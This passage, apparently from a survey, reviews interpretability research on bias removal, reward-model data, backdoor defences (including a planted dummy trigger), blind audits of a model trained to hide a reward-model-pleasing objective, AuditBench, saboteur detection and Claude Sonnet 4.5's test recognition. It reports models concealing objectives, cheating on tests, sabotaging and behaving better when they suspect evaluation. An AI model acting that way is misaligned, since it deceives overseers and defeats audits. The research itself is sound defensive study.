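Reading the latents first clearly beat random choice, but that control is weak. The random latents evidently came from the whole dictionary, where most latents have nothing to do with the classifier, so removing them changed almost nothing. A stricter control would ablate 55 random latents out of the 67 that the first step had kept. On average, it would remove 45 of the 55 irrelevant latents and 10 of the 12 relevant ones. Neither experiment isolates the value of the reader's contribution, which was choosing the 12 latents to spare.

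The fifth row is a better comparison. In it, a rule chose the same number of latents from the same shortlist, taking those that most affected how well the classifier predicted gender in the balanced data. On Pythia, the rule matched the reader's overall accuracy but did worse on the worst group. On Gemma, it did somewhat better on both measures. So a person reading the latents did about as well as a rule that used gender labels on data where gender and profession are uncorrelated. SHIFT is meant for cases where those labels aren't available.

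Neither approach worked on neurons. A person couldn't judge them, because almost none had a recognisable meaning, and the rule failed because the neurons that mattered most for gender also mattered for profession.

SHIFT's main claimed advantage is that nobody has to know the unwanted signal in advance. This experiment doesn't fully test that, because the researchers had built the dataset around gender and knew to look for it when they read the latents. Someone who didn't know might have kept some of the 55 latents, or failed to recognise a less familiar shortcut.

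### Cheaper ways to get the same result

A post on the Alignment Forum, *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, argues that the task was too easy to show that SAEs are useful. Ten of the 55 latents on Pythia came from the embedding, the stage before the first layer, where the activations represent little more than single tokens. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, while ablating only the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

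The post also reports an experiment that used no latents. Pronouns and gendered titles were deleted from the biographies, and a classifier was then trained on the biased data. With activations from Pythia's first layer, it reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with retraining. With the fourth layer, as in the original experiment, it reached only 86.5%. On another model, a classifier that used only the embedding reached 92.7%.

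The post doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. Deleting words works only if the shortcut consists of words that someone can list. No list of words could separate correct answers from answers that merely please the user, a distinction closer to the one that matters for safety. The post suggests trying SHIFT on that problem, in the models that score answers during training.

*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, uses a rule to choose which latents to remove, instead of having someone read them first. It trains a small classifier to predict the unwanted signal, such as gender, and ablates the latents that contribute most to the classifier's predictions. Human and language-model judges then checked the chosen latents and found that they fit the concept. So where labels for the unwanted signal exist, a reader would mostly confirm the rule's choices. But the judges looked only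 at latents the rule had chosen, so they couldn't have found relevant ones that it missed.

### Blocking directions while the model trains

SHIFT repairs a classifier after it has learned the wrong thing. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes selected directions during training so that the model never learns to rely on them. For an unwanted direction $d$ of length one, the model trains on the ablated activations $x' = x - (x \cdot d)\,d$ in place of $x$. This also changes what the model can learn. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $x'$, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to $x$:

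$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x} = g - (g \cdot d)\,d$$

The gradient no longer has a component along $d$, so strengthening that direction does not lower the loss and training does not encourage it. For emergent misalignment, the hope is that a model trained on insecure code will learn to write such code without also becoming malicious. It can still become malicious if other directions carry the same information. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* lists the work of Casademunt and colleagues among follow-ups to SHIFT with promising results on more complex data, though still in fairly artificial settings.

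Someone still has to select the directions, and picking the ones that training strengthened most is a poor rule. Training on insecure code presumably strengthens directions for insecure code as well as for malice, so removing the most strengthened ones could block the task itself. Also, in OpenAI's search, the latents whose activations rose most weren't the ones that caused the most misalignment.

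*BLOCK-EM* (2026) selects latents by their causal link to misalignment. During fine-tuning, it runs a frozen copy of the base model on the same inputs and compares the strengths of the selected latents in the two models. It penalizes a latent that promotes misalignment only if its strength rises above the base model's value, and a latent that protects against misalignment only if its strength falls below that value. For example, if a harmful latent has a strength of 0.4 in the base model, the method penalizes a rise to 0.9 but not a fall to 0.2.

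This is gentler than ablation, because the model can still use each latent as much as before, for instance to follow a story about a villain. But misalignment can return if training continues long enough. A developer therefore can't assume that the latent that caused the problem in one model is its only possible cause.

### A rule followed by a language model's filter

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, combine a rule with reading by a language model. They study reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. They trained reward models based on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B on about 102,000 safety-related pairs, then trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on the reward models' activations.

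The rule ranks latents by how differently they respond to preferred and rejected answers. If $h_i^+$ and $h_i^-$ are latent $i$'s total strengths on the two groups, its score is

$$s_i = \frac{h_i^+ - h_i^-}{h_i^+ + h_i^- + C}$$

where $C$ is the average of $h_i^+ + h_i^-$ over all latents. The constant stops rarely active latents from ranking high by accident. With $C = 100$, totals of 300 and 100 give a score of 0.4, while totals of 3 and 1 give only 0.02, even though the ratio is the same.

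GPT-4o then reads examples for the latents with the largest scores in either direction and rates each latent's relevance to safety from 1 to 5. Only latents rated 5 are kept, to discard those that separate the two groups for reasons unrelated to safety. The main experiments use 32 of the latents rated 5.

Shi and colleagues use the 32 latents, rather than ablating them, to remove or alter training data. They give each pair a higher score the more its preferred answer activates the "safe" latents, and the less it activates the "unsafe" ones, relative to the rejected answer. They clean the data by dropping the lowest-scoring pairs. To show how much influence the latents have, they instead swap the preferred and rejected answers in the highest-scoring pairs. They then train a new reward model on the altered data. The table shows the 1B model's scores on a standard test.

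| How the pairs were chosen | Safety, 5% swapped | Chat, 5% swapped | Safety, 4% dropped | Chat, 4% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data left unchanged | 92.3 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 | 93.0 | 91.1 |
| By the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 | 92.8 | 88.8 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's scores | 91.9 | 76.8 | 92.6 | 89.4 |
| By the 32 latents | 71.8 | 91.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The sabotage is impressive because it damages the model's judgement of safety but leaves its judgement of ordinary chat intact. The benefit from cleaning is much smaller, at 1.9 points, and depends on the number of latents. With 16 or 64 latents instead of 32, dropping 4% of the pairs gave scores of 93.0 and 93.4, hardly better than dropping pairs at random.

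Shi and colleagues report no version without GPT-4o's filter, so their experiment doesn't show how much the filter contributed. The rule may have already excluded most of the latents that the filter would remove, because GPT-4o's ratings clustered near 5 for the 100 latents with the largest scores but were spread widely for 100 random latents. In a separate check on 500 random latents, people gave the same rating as GPT-4o over 80% of the time. This shows that the filter is a fair substitute for a human reader, but not that either is needed.

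The labels would also have been a bad guide to which latents count as safe. The top-ranked latent, #1472, has a score of +0.59, so it is more active on preferred answers, but GPT-4o described it as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material. The description of latent #11702 is about avoiding harm and promoting respect, but the paper lists it among the latents that are more active on rejected answers. Sorting by description would have put both latents on the wrong side. Shi and colleagues avoided this error because they take the direction from the activations and use GPT-4o only to judge relevance.

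Measuring each latent's effect might replace the filter. When the researchers multiplied the strength of one latent, #3389, by five, the reward model's scores for preferred answers rose by an average of 1.04 for 20 safety pairs and 0.02 for 20 chat pairs. Keeping only latents with that pattern would require no descriptions, although someone would still have to decide which pairs are about safety.

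### Planting a backdoor to remove another

In the examples so far, someone or something has to pick out a feature. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to weaken a backdoor without finding its trigger or the part of the model that implements it. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to remove it, which also largely removes the unknown one.

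The idea depends on the two backdoors working in a similar way inside the model. To test this, Iwahana and colleagues measured how much a trigger $t$ shifts the activations $h_l$ at layer $l$, averaged over a set $D$ of prompts:

$$\mathrm{TAC}_l(t) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\big[h_l(x \text{ with } t) - h_l(x)\big]$$

All the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests. The triggers were words or strings of letters, styles such as Shakespearean English, or sentence structures. For two triggers of the same type, the shifts had cosine similarities of 0.8–1.0 in the middle and later layers. For different types, the similarities were mostly 0.6–0.8.

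The shifts might be similar only because both triggers lead to similar answers. To check this, the researchers compared the backdoors with a jailbreak suffix that worked without any backdoor. On 16 prompts where all three produced very similar answers, the two backdoors' shifts were closer to each other than either was to the suffix's. This supports a shared mechanism, but the models had learned both backdoors in the same round of training, which may have made a shared mechanism more likely.

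To plant the dummy backdoor, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model on 200 harmful requests containing the word "BadMagic", each paired with a harmful answer, mixed with ordinary harmful requests and refusals. The defender then fine-tunes the model on 200 more requests with "BadMagic", now paired with refusals. Both stages together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor.

The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with 99 harmful requests when the unknown trigger was present. One percentage point is about one request.

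| Defence | Random string | Shakespearean style | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 92.9% | 77.8% |
| Fine-tuning on refusals only | 57.6% | 87.9% | 24.2% |
| BEEAR, an earlier method | 8.1% | 58.6% | 16.2% |
| Planting and removing a dummy | 1.0% | 7.1% | 2.0% |

The second row matters most because it shows that the defence does more than teach the model to refuse. BEEAR comes close to the dummy method on the first backdoor, but it cut the model's helpfulness score from 5.3 to 1.6 out of 10. The dummy method left Llama's helpfulness about the same or slightly better. Mistral 7B's score fell from about 4.6 to 4.1, although the paper claims no substantial degradation.

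The method also worked on three unknown backdoors at once and on Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters. In another test, the backdoors made models give wrong answers to mathematics problems. With the unknown trigger present, Llama answered 2% of the problems correctly before the dummy was removed and 70.5% afterwards.

The defender doesn't have to describe how the backdoor works, but must know what it makes the model do. When the dummy made the model insult users and the unknown backdoor made it comply with harmful requests, removing the dummy helped much less. Compliance fell from 79.8% to 61.6% on Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% on Qwen, but didn't fall on Mistral. A defender could plant a dummy for each kind of attack they can think of, but this would take more work, put the model's usefulness at greater risk, and still miss attacks they hadn't thought of.

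The results come from single training runs, and Iwahana and colleagues used a keyword search to identify refusals. They also didn't test the defence against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker could try to train a backdoor that shifts the activations in an unusual direction, so that removing a dummy would leave the backdoor in place.

### When reading is worth the effort

Reading features before removing them helps most when no measurement can separate the wanted behaviour from the unwanted one. On the biased biographies, the reader's only advantage was being able to tell the two apart without such a measurement. Once the researchers had balanced data with gender labels, a rule could choose which features to remove about as well as the reader, and it would scale to shortlists far longer than 67. The backdoor defence used examples of the attack instead of labels. A developer who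 can produce examples of the fault, or score it, should probably start with a rule.

Even then, somebody had to suspect that gender was a problem before labelling it, or suspect a jailbreak backdoor before planting one. Reading the features might reveal a fault that nobody had suspected, which would be a better reason to read them, but neither SHIFT's test nor SAFER's was designed to show this.

A reader who is unsure about a latent should usually remove it if the classifier can be retrained. On Gemma, ablating 43 of the 46 latents left the classifier with only 76% accuracy on profession, but retraining on the same biased data raised it to 95%. Keeping a gender latent by mistake is harder to fix, because retraining would teach the classifier to use it again, and accuracy on the biased data would still look excellent.

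## The blind audit of a model with a hidden objective

Unlike SHIFT and SAFER, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, tested whether reading latents can reveal a fault that nobody suspected. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a secret fault and challenged four teams of researchers to find it.

The fault was a hidden objective. The paper defines a model as having an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective in a wide variety of settings, including ones absent from its training. The objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked. This definition concerns only behaviour, so the model need not represent the objective internally.

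### An objective built from invented biases

The objective was to do whatever the model believed reward models favour, even when it knew that users wouldn't want it. Marks and colleagues invented 52 biases for reward models to have. For example, reward models supposedly gave recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, and gave health advice lower scores for suggesting a doctor. The training had three parts:

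1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 522,670 documents, including paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, about a fictional Oxford study that had discovered the biases. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on them. This taught it about the biases but barely changed its behaviour.
2. They fine-tuned the model on about 74,000 answers, many of which exploited some of the biases, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for exploiting 47 of them.
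3. During the same reinforcement learning, a quarter of the prompts tried to make the model reveal its objective, and any mention of the biases brought a large penalty. On new prompts of this kind, the share of answers that discussed the biases fell from 39% to 3%.

The other five biases earned no reward, and the researchers removed from the fine-tuning data any answer where they detected that one of the five could have applied. One was a bias toward ending a poem with an extra rhyme about the poem itself, and another was toward complimenting users who write in Chinese. Their only connection to the other 47 is that the model was trained on text that described reward models as giving high scores to all of them. Learning 47 separate habits would not explain why the model also showed these five.

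The table gives the percentage of answers that exploited a bias, out of those where it could have applied.

| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Claude 3.5 Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After fine-tuning on answers | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original model's figures are above zero because some responses match a bias anyway, such as recipes that would normally contain chocolate. When the researchers repeated the training without the documents, use of the held-out biases rose only from 17% to 20%, so most of the rise to 45% depended on the documents. The filter had missed a few examples of the held-out biases, but use of these biases also rose in a run that skipped the fine-tuning and used only reinforcement learning.

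In another test, the prompt included a news article about a new bias. The trained model exploited this bias more often when the article attributed it to reward models rather than to, say, mathematicians. This is good evidence of a general objective, although the model still ignored the held-out biases more than half the time.

### Four teams and a deadline

The teams had about a day to look for any "concerning" behaviours. The organisers would then show them one behaviour, the extra rhyme at the end of poems, and give them about two more days to explain it (one day for Team 4). To win, a team had to explain that the rhymes came from the model exploiting biases it had learned about, and identify more than 90% of those biases.

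Teams 1 to 3 received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The pre-training sample had 4.5 million text sequences, and about 1 in 10,000 contained the planted documents. Team 4 could only send the model messages and read its replies. The hours in the table are the time a team took to discover that the model knew about the fictional biases. After that, a team could ask the model to list them, or search the data.

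| Team | Access | SAEs allowed | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights and data | yes | 1.5 | 1.5 | yes |
| 2 | weights and data | yes | 11 | 31 | yes |
| 3 | weights and data | no | 6 | 10 | yes |
| 4 | messages only | no | 14+ | 70+ | no |

Teams 1 and 2 started as one team. One member, working from New York, found the planted documents in 90 minutes, before most of the California members were awake, so the organisers split the team and let the others carry on. The difference in hours doesn't show much, because the teams varied in size and background. In an earlier trial on a prototype model, a researcher with the same tools as Teams 1 and 2 failed to find the objective in nine hours.

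Three teams succeeded, all by finding the planted documents. Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. Without access to the data, Team 4 couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each behaviour into the model directly. The other teams could check the chat data and see that it didn't contain examples of every behaviour.

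### From a list of latents to a hypothesis

The game's instructions mentioned potentially concerning behaviours, so Team 1's researcher wrote sentences on that theme and looked at which latents were active as the model processed them. The second of these sentences was "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors."

The researcher ranked the latents by how strongly they activated on the final full stop and inspected them one by one. After almost 200, the researcher found one whose strongest examples were about biases in reward models. These examples came from the planted documents, so reading them gave the researcher a description of the latent, the incriminating training data and the hypothesis together.

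Team 2 took longer. It began by chatting with the model and listing its quirks. It then found a latent that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject to display a quirk, such as recommending films. The team looked up latents with similar directions, and one of these led to some of the 44 fine-tuning examples in which the organisers had accidentally left a tag for private reasoning. The team got the model to reveal more quirks by starting its answers with that tag. Finally, the team combined the quirks in one prompt, and the eighth most active latent on that prompt was about reward-model biases.

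Much of this work needed no labels. A computer can rank latents by strength, find latents with similar directions and retrieve the texts that activate them. But Team 1's prompt already contained the human concept of concerning behaviour, and someone still had to read the retrieved texts to notice which were suspicious.

After the game, Marks and colleagues found two ways to shorten the list without such a suggestive prompt. The first was to look at which latents were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In 100 ordinary chats, 83 latents were active on more than 90% of these markers, and two of them concerned reward-model biases. The researchers thought of this test only after noticing one of these two on the marker, so a blind auditor might not have tried it.

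The second way was to steer with each latent and measure how much this changed the probability of a quirk, such as adding chocolate to a lasagne recipe. This also ranked the bias latents highly, but only when the steering was strong and the researchers ignored the direction of the effect. Strengthening a bias latent made some quirks less likely, and the researchers didn't know why.

Steering could in principle have helped auditors group quirks by cause, as well as choose which latents to read. If one latent affects both chocolate in recipes and rhymes at the end of poems, the two quirks probably share a cause, and an auditor could conclude that without knowing what the latent represents. Nobody in the game tried this, and it would not have identified the cause itself, which was the answer the organisers wanted.

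### Reaching the same documents without an SAE

Team 3 used a method that needs no access to the model's internals. The team started the model's answers with a phrase about what to avoid mentioning, then let the model continue. Among hundreds of continuations, the team noticed references to reward models and an Oxford study. The model's reinforcement learning had included attacks like this one, but for one such prompt, 11% of the continuations still mentioned reward models or the training that uses them.

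The team was about to search the data for those words when a search for the name "Carlos Mendoza" turned up a planted document. Claude had reused the same fictional names in many documents, and this one also appeared in the reinforcement learning data. An auditor of a real model couldn't count on such a coincidence, but the search the team had planned would also have worked.

Semantic search, a still simpler method, would have been enough. It uses a small separate model to rank documents by how similar their meaning is to a query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, a planted document ranked 20th, so an auditor could have found it by reading 20 documents instead of inspecting almost 200 latents.

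This changed the researchers' view of Team 1's success. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the project, says the researchers were at first "astonished", because the SAE seemed to have extracted knowledge that the model was hiding. But semantic search can't extract knowledge from the audited model, because it doesn't use that model. The latent may have responded to text about AI systems misbehaving, which both the prompt and the documents contained.

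SAEs still had an advantage when the researchers started from an example of a quirk instead of a description. Searching for a recipe with misplaced chocolate returns other recipes, but the SAE had a bias latent that was active while the model wrote such answers. When the model gave gold's atomic number in an answer about wedding rings, this latent ranked 18th out of a million. On a poem with an extra rhyme, it ranked 51st. These tests weren't blind, and they used a better SAE than the teams had during the game.

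Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle provide value in an audit, but say they would need more blind experiments to be confident of this or to know whether it holds for realistic audits. They also warn that the planted documents made the game easier, because real training data may never state a model's objective. This caveat applies especially to Team 1's method, because the latent was easy to interpret when its strongest examples explained the objective in plain English. Without such documents, an auditor might find the same latent and learn only that it was active on chocolate recipes, atomic numbers and certain poems.

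### Forty-three latents that separate two kinds of answer

Outside researchers couldn't study Anthropic's model directly, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained a similar one from Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its data (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). They report that simple methods based on the model's answers failed to uncover the objective, but that a latent from an SAE for the original Llama was related to the behaviour.

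An independent researcher then used the released data to compare answers that concealed the objective with answers that confessed it, using 3,573 pairs with one answer of each kind to the same prompt. The researcher ran every answer through the model, averaged the activations over the answer's tokens, and used a public SAE to convert the average into the strengths of 65,536 latents. The researcher then used a statistical test to compare each latent's strengths between the two groups.

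With so many tests, some differences will look significant by chance. The researcher therefore divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of latents:

$$\frac{0.05}{65{,}536} \approx 7.6 \times 10^{-7}$$

The write-up reports that 43 latents passed, all of them more active on the concealing answers. Nobody had to interpret the latents to find this out. The researcher read examples afterwards and described one latent as generic self-description by an AI and another as praise for the question followed by a change of subject.

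The difference is probably real, but much smaller than the p-values make it seem. The smallest published p-value, for latent #6725, is about $5 \times 10^{-30}$. Under the test in the published code, that puts the two averages only about 0.27 standard deviations apart. If the strengths followed bell curves, the latent would distinguish concealing answers from confessing ones with an AUROC of about 0.58, which is little better than guessing. All 43 latents together might do better, but the analysis doesn't report a combined detector.

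The write-up also contains errors. One of the five latents it lists as passing has a p-value of $4.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which is above the threshold. It describes the tests as paired, but the code treats the two groups as independent. These errors wouldn't account for such a small p-value, but they make the exact count of 43 doubtful.

The more serious problem is that the latents may be responding to wording, since concealing answers and confessing ones use different words. The original Llama, which had no hidden objective, showed part of the same difference on some latents when it read the same answers. The researcher listed latent #57634 as a consistent difference even though it fell far short of the threshold, and its difference was larger in the original Llama than in the trained model. Latent #33404 is more promising because its difference was close to zero in the original Llama.

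The researcher repeated the test, comparing answers that exploited the biases with answers that didn't, and the concealment latents showed no difference. They therefore don't seem to indicate when the model is pursuing its objective. At best, they indicate that an answer is evasive, but not what the model is evading. Someone who already knew the objective also had to sort the answers into concealing and confessing before the test.

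### AuditBench and automated investigators

One model and four teams are too few to show which tools help. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for *AuditBench* and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained half the models on example conversations showing the behaviour and half on documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess.

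The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under investigation, and the researchers gave it one extra tool at a time. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool and could make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten guesses correct.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
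|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of prompts where the model writes the user's message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers with the first words supplied | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. In each, another model writes many varied prompts and the agent reads the results. When the agent had to write the raw text itself, it didn't use the tool at all in two thirds of its runs.

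Internal tools helped only on the easier models. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The SAE gave little benefit on any type of model, although it did help with one behaviour, scepticism of AI regulation. On a model with that behaviour, the agent succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with the SAE and 1 of 16 without it, but in 15 of 16 with either of two tools that needed no internal access.

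This tested the labels more than the latents. The SAE tool gave the agent ready-made descriptions of the latents that were most active on 50 standard prompts, after a language model had removed those about grammar and those that didn't fit together. The agent couldn't steer with a latent or compare the latent's strength with its strength in the original Llama. It also had no training data, which had been crucial in Anthropic's game.

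Even a good description was sometimes not enough for the agent to find the hidden behavior. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. The SAE tool returned a label about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis against evidence is easier than thinking of the right one.

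Auditors have done better when the model doesn't try to hide its objective. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the methods that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. The saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they were doing, so the result is little evidence of how well auditors would do with a model like the one in the auditing game.

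### Whether an objective has to be stated

An anomaly detector needs only a reference and a threshold, so it can flag an input before anyone knows what is wrong. Arguably, an auditor can't detect an objective this way. Under the auditing game's definition, an objective is partly a claim about what the model will do in untested settings. To test that claim, an auditor has to state it and work out what it predicts.

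Judging whether an objective is bad also requires stating it. Adding chocolate to an omelette is odd but harmless, and so are most of the other behaviours. A developer should be worried that the model knowingly puts a reward model's scores ahead of what users want. Marks and colleagues note that a model could show the same 52 behaviours for a different reason. A list of the behaviours, or of the latents that accompany them, wouldn't distinguish the two models.

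However, a developer may not need to judge the objective before acting. If a new model differs from a trusted earlier version in ways that nobody intended, the developer can reject it or retrain it until the differences disappear. This would work even for objectives that nobody can put into words. The game didn't test the idea, because the teams weren't allowed to extract activations from any other model. Marks and colleagues later tried comparing the model's features across stages of training, and found this ineffective, but their attempt was too brief for them to be confident in that result.

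A developer who rejects models for being different will also reject good ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes a similar problem in detecting models that hide their abilities. Investigators could expose some of these models by training them to do their best and checking for higher scores. But some honest models' scores rose too, so relying on a rise alone led to false accusations.

Retraining on a difference is riskier than rejecting the model, because retraining may remove the visible difference but leave the objective. In Anthropic's game, reinforcement learning cut the model's confessions from 39% to 3%, while its use of the held-out biases rose from 34% to 45%. The same stage also rewarded the model for exploiting the other biases, so the secrecy training didn't necessarily cause the rise. But a developer who tracked only confessions would have thought the model was improving.

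Rejecting the model avoids this problem, but the developer then has to train a replacement, which may learn the same objective if the planted documents are still in the data. A developer who knows the objective can test the replacement by inventing a 53rd bias, telling the model that reward models have it, and seeing whether the model starts to exploit it. Without knowing the objective, the developer could check whether the original differences are gone, but couldn't predict what else the model might do.

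## Comparing training snapshots before release: Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its successors

Marks and colleagues had found little by comparing their model's features across stages of training. Six months after they published the auditing game, a similar comparison guided an audit of a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic believes this was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals, and describes it in the system card, the report on testing that it published with the model in September 2025.

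The audit's main subject became evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still do harm in use. Models rarely take harmful actions in trials where they say they are being tested. A developer could discount those trials, but this works only if the model always says so when it suspects a test. Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned tests increasingly often during training. The researchers wanted to know whether it also recognised tests without saying so, and whether this changed its behaviour.

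### Ranking latents between two snapshots

A snapshot is a copy of the model saved partway through training. The researchers trained one SAE on the middle layer of a snapshot from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed about the same on other snapshots. Then they ran an early snapshot and the final model on the same test sets, averaged each latent's activation over all tokens, and ranked the latents by how much their averages had risen.

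An SAE trained on one snapshot may have no latent for a feature that appeared later. If that feature were active on few tokens, the missing latent would barely raise the reconstruction error. The method is therefore better at detecting increased use of old features than at finding new ones.

Four of the test sets tempted the model to misbehave. One was a set of "synthetic honeypots", generated scenarios in which the model works as an agent and has a motive and an opportunity to do something wrong. The other three involved blackmail, research sabotage and financial crimes. The researchers also used questions about the model's opinions, a sycophancy test and, mostly as controls, ordinary chat questions and random pre-training documents.

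Activations hardly changed on the documents but changed a lot on the chat questions, mostly in latents for conversation format. A large rise is therefore not evidence that a latent matters for safety. On all four misbehaviour sets, latents for fake or artificial content were among the ten that rose most.

On three of those sets, the averages included the model's own answers, so a latent for fakery could have risen there because the final model wrote more often that the scenario looked like a test. On the synthetic honeypots, the researchers measured only the prompts, which were the same for both snapshots, so the rise must come from how the model processes them. However, Sonnet 4.5's training had included very similar scenarios, and the model may have learned to recognise their style.

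### Which latents the researchers pursued

A language model labelled most of the latents, and people replaced the labels of some that interested them. The table shows where seven latents ranked by rise, with a dash where one did not reach the top ten. The researchers chose the first four for their main experiment. (JSON is a common format for data. Rationalism here means an online movement that often discusses AI safety.)

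| Label | Honeypots | Blackmail | Sabotage | Financial crimes | Label from | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content | 1 | 5 | 1 | 3 | a person | yes |
| Machine-generated text | 9 | 1 | 8 | – | a person | yes |
| Rationalism and AI safety | – | 2 | – | 9 | a person | yes |
| Fictional content and entities | – | 7 | – | – | a person | yes |
| Sexual roleplay | – | 4 | 9 | 1 | a person | no |
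| Colons after JSON field names | 6 | – | 4 | 4 | a model | no |
| Harmful "how to" requests | 5 | – | – | 2 | a model | no |

Choosing by rank alone would not have produced these four latents. The latent for fictional content appeared on only one list, in seventh place, while the one for sexual roleplay appeared on three and came first on financial crimes. Anthropic doesn't explain why a latent for sexual roleplay would rise on scenarios about financial crime. If it responds to roleplay in general, it may belong with the other four. Anthropic also doesn't give the automatic labels that people replaced, so it is unclear whether those labels would have led to the same choice. When OpenAI searched for the causes of emergent misalignment, it instead steered with its 1,000 top-ranked latents before naming any.

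Anthropic also drew some reassuring conclusions from the labels. The latents that fell most included one for mystical and often harmful AI characters and one for jailbreaks that describe misaligned AIs, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model had really improved. It also found no latents related to deception or secrecy among the changes, which it counts as evidence against strategic deception, though it calls the experiments "far from airtight". The caution is justified, because a latent that matters for deception could have a label about something else.

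### Logit difference amplification

The researchers also compared the models without using any features. Logits are the scores that a model gives to each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Logit difference amplification, which the researchers took from work by Aranguri and McGrath, exaggerates whatever distinguishes a new model's logits from an old one's:

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}})$$

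Setting $\alpha$ to −1 gives the old model, and setting it to 0 gives the new one. Positive values go beyond the new model in the direction of the change.

Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, and one of them begins a remark about being in a test. The old model gives it a probability of 0.1% and the new model 1%. With $\alpha = 1$, each token's probability is proportional to $p_{\text{new}}^2 / p_{\text{old}}$:

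$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.001} = 0.1, \qquad \frac{0.99^2}{0.999} = 0.981, \qquad \frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.981} = 9.3\%$$

The remark would normally appear in about 1 in 100 answers, but it appears in about 1 in 11 of the amplified model's answers. Finding rare changes in behaviour therefore takes far fewer answers with amplification.

On the synthetic honeypots, amplifying the difference between Sonnet 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 made the model say more often, and often earlier in its answer, that it was in a test. In one scenario where the model could tamper with files in its own interest, Sonnet 4.5 began analysing the situation without mentioning a test, while the amplified model immediately said that the scenario seemed designed to put pressure on it. Anthropic takes such cases as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise tests even when it is unlikely to say so.

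On other test sets, the most notable effect was bluntness. The amplified model sometimes answered a user's false claim by offering "a reality check". Anthropic suspects that the training against sycophancy caused this and could lead to rudeness if taken too far. Finding this change required reading the model's answers, but not interpreting any latents. If the old and new models respond to a prompt in the same way, the method has no difference to amplify, so it misses any behaviour whose secret trigger is not in the prompts.

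### Suppressing the recognition of tests

To test whether evaluation awareness affected the model's behaviour, the researchers steered Sonnet 4.5 away from 14 directions, one at a time. Four were the latents chosen from the rankings. Six more were SAE latents found less systematically, for example by looking at which latents were active when the model said it was in a test. Their labels included "living in a simulation or dream" and "lessons or tests from fate or God".

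The last four were contrastive vectors, which don't require an SAE. For each, the researchers wrote two short prompts that differed in one respect, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario", and subtracted the activations on the second from those on the first. The researchers therefore chose the human concept when they wrote the prompts, before they measured any activations.

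The main test used 100 synthetic honeypots. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 said in over 80% of them that it was in a test.

| Model and steering | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered away from ten random latents, one at a time | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered away from the 14 chosen directions, one at a time | 0% to 8–9%, mostly 0% or 1–5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no steering | about 11% |

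All 14 directions made the model mention tests much less often, and random latents, used as a control, had a smaller effect. This control is important because strong steering can disrupt a model whatever the direction represents. Ten random latents produced no misaligned actions in a total of 1,000 trials, so a rate of 8% or 9% is very unlikely to be due to chance. The low rates are less convincing because one misaligned action in 100 trials is hard to distinguish from none.
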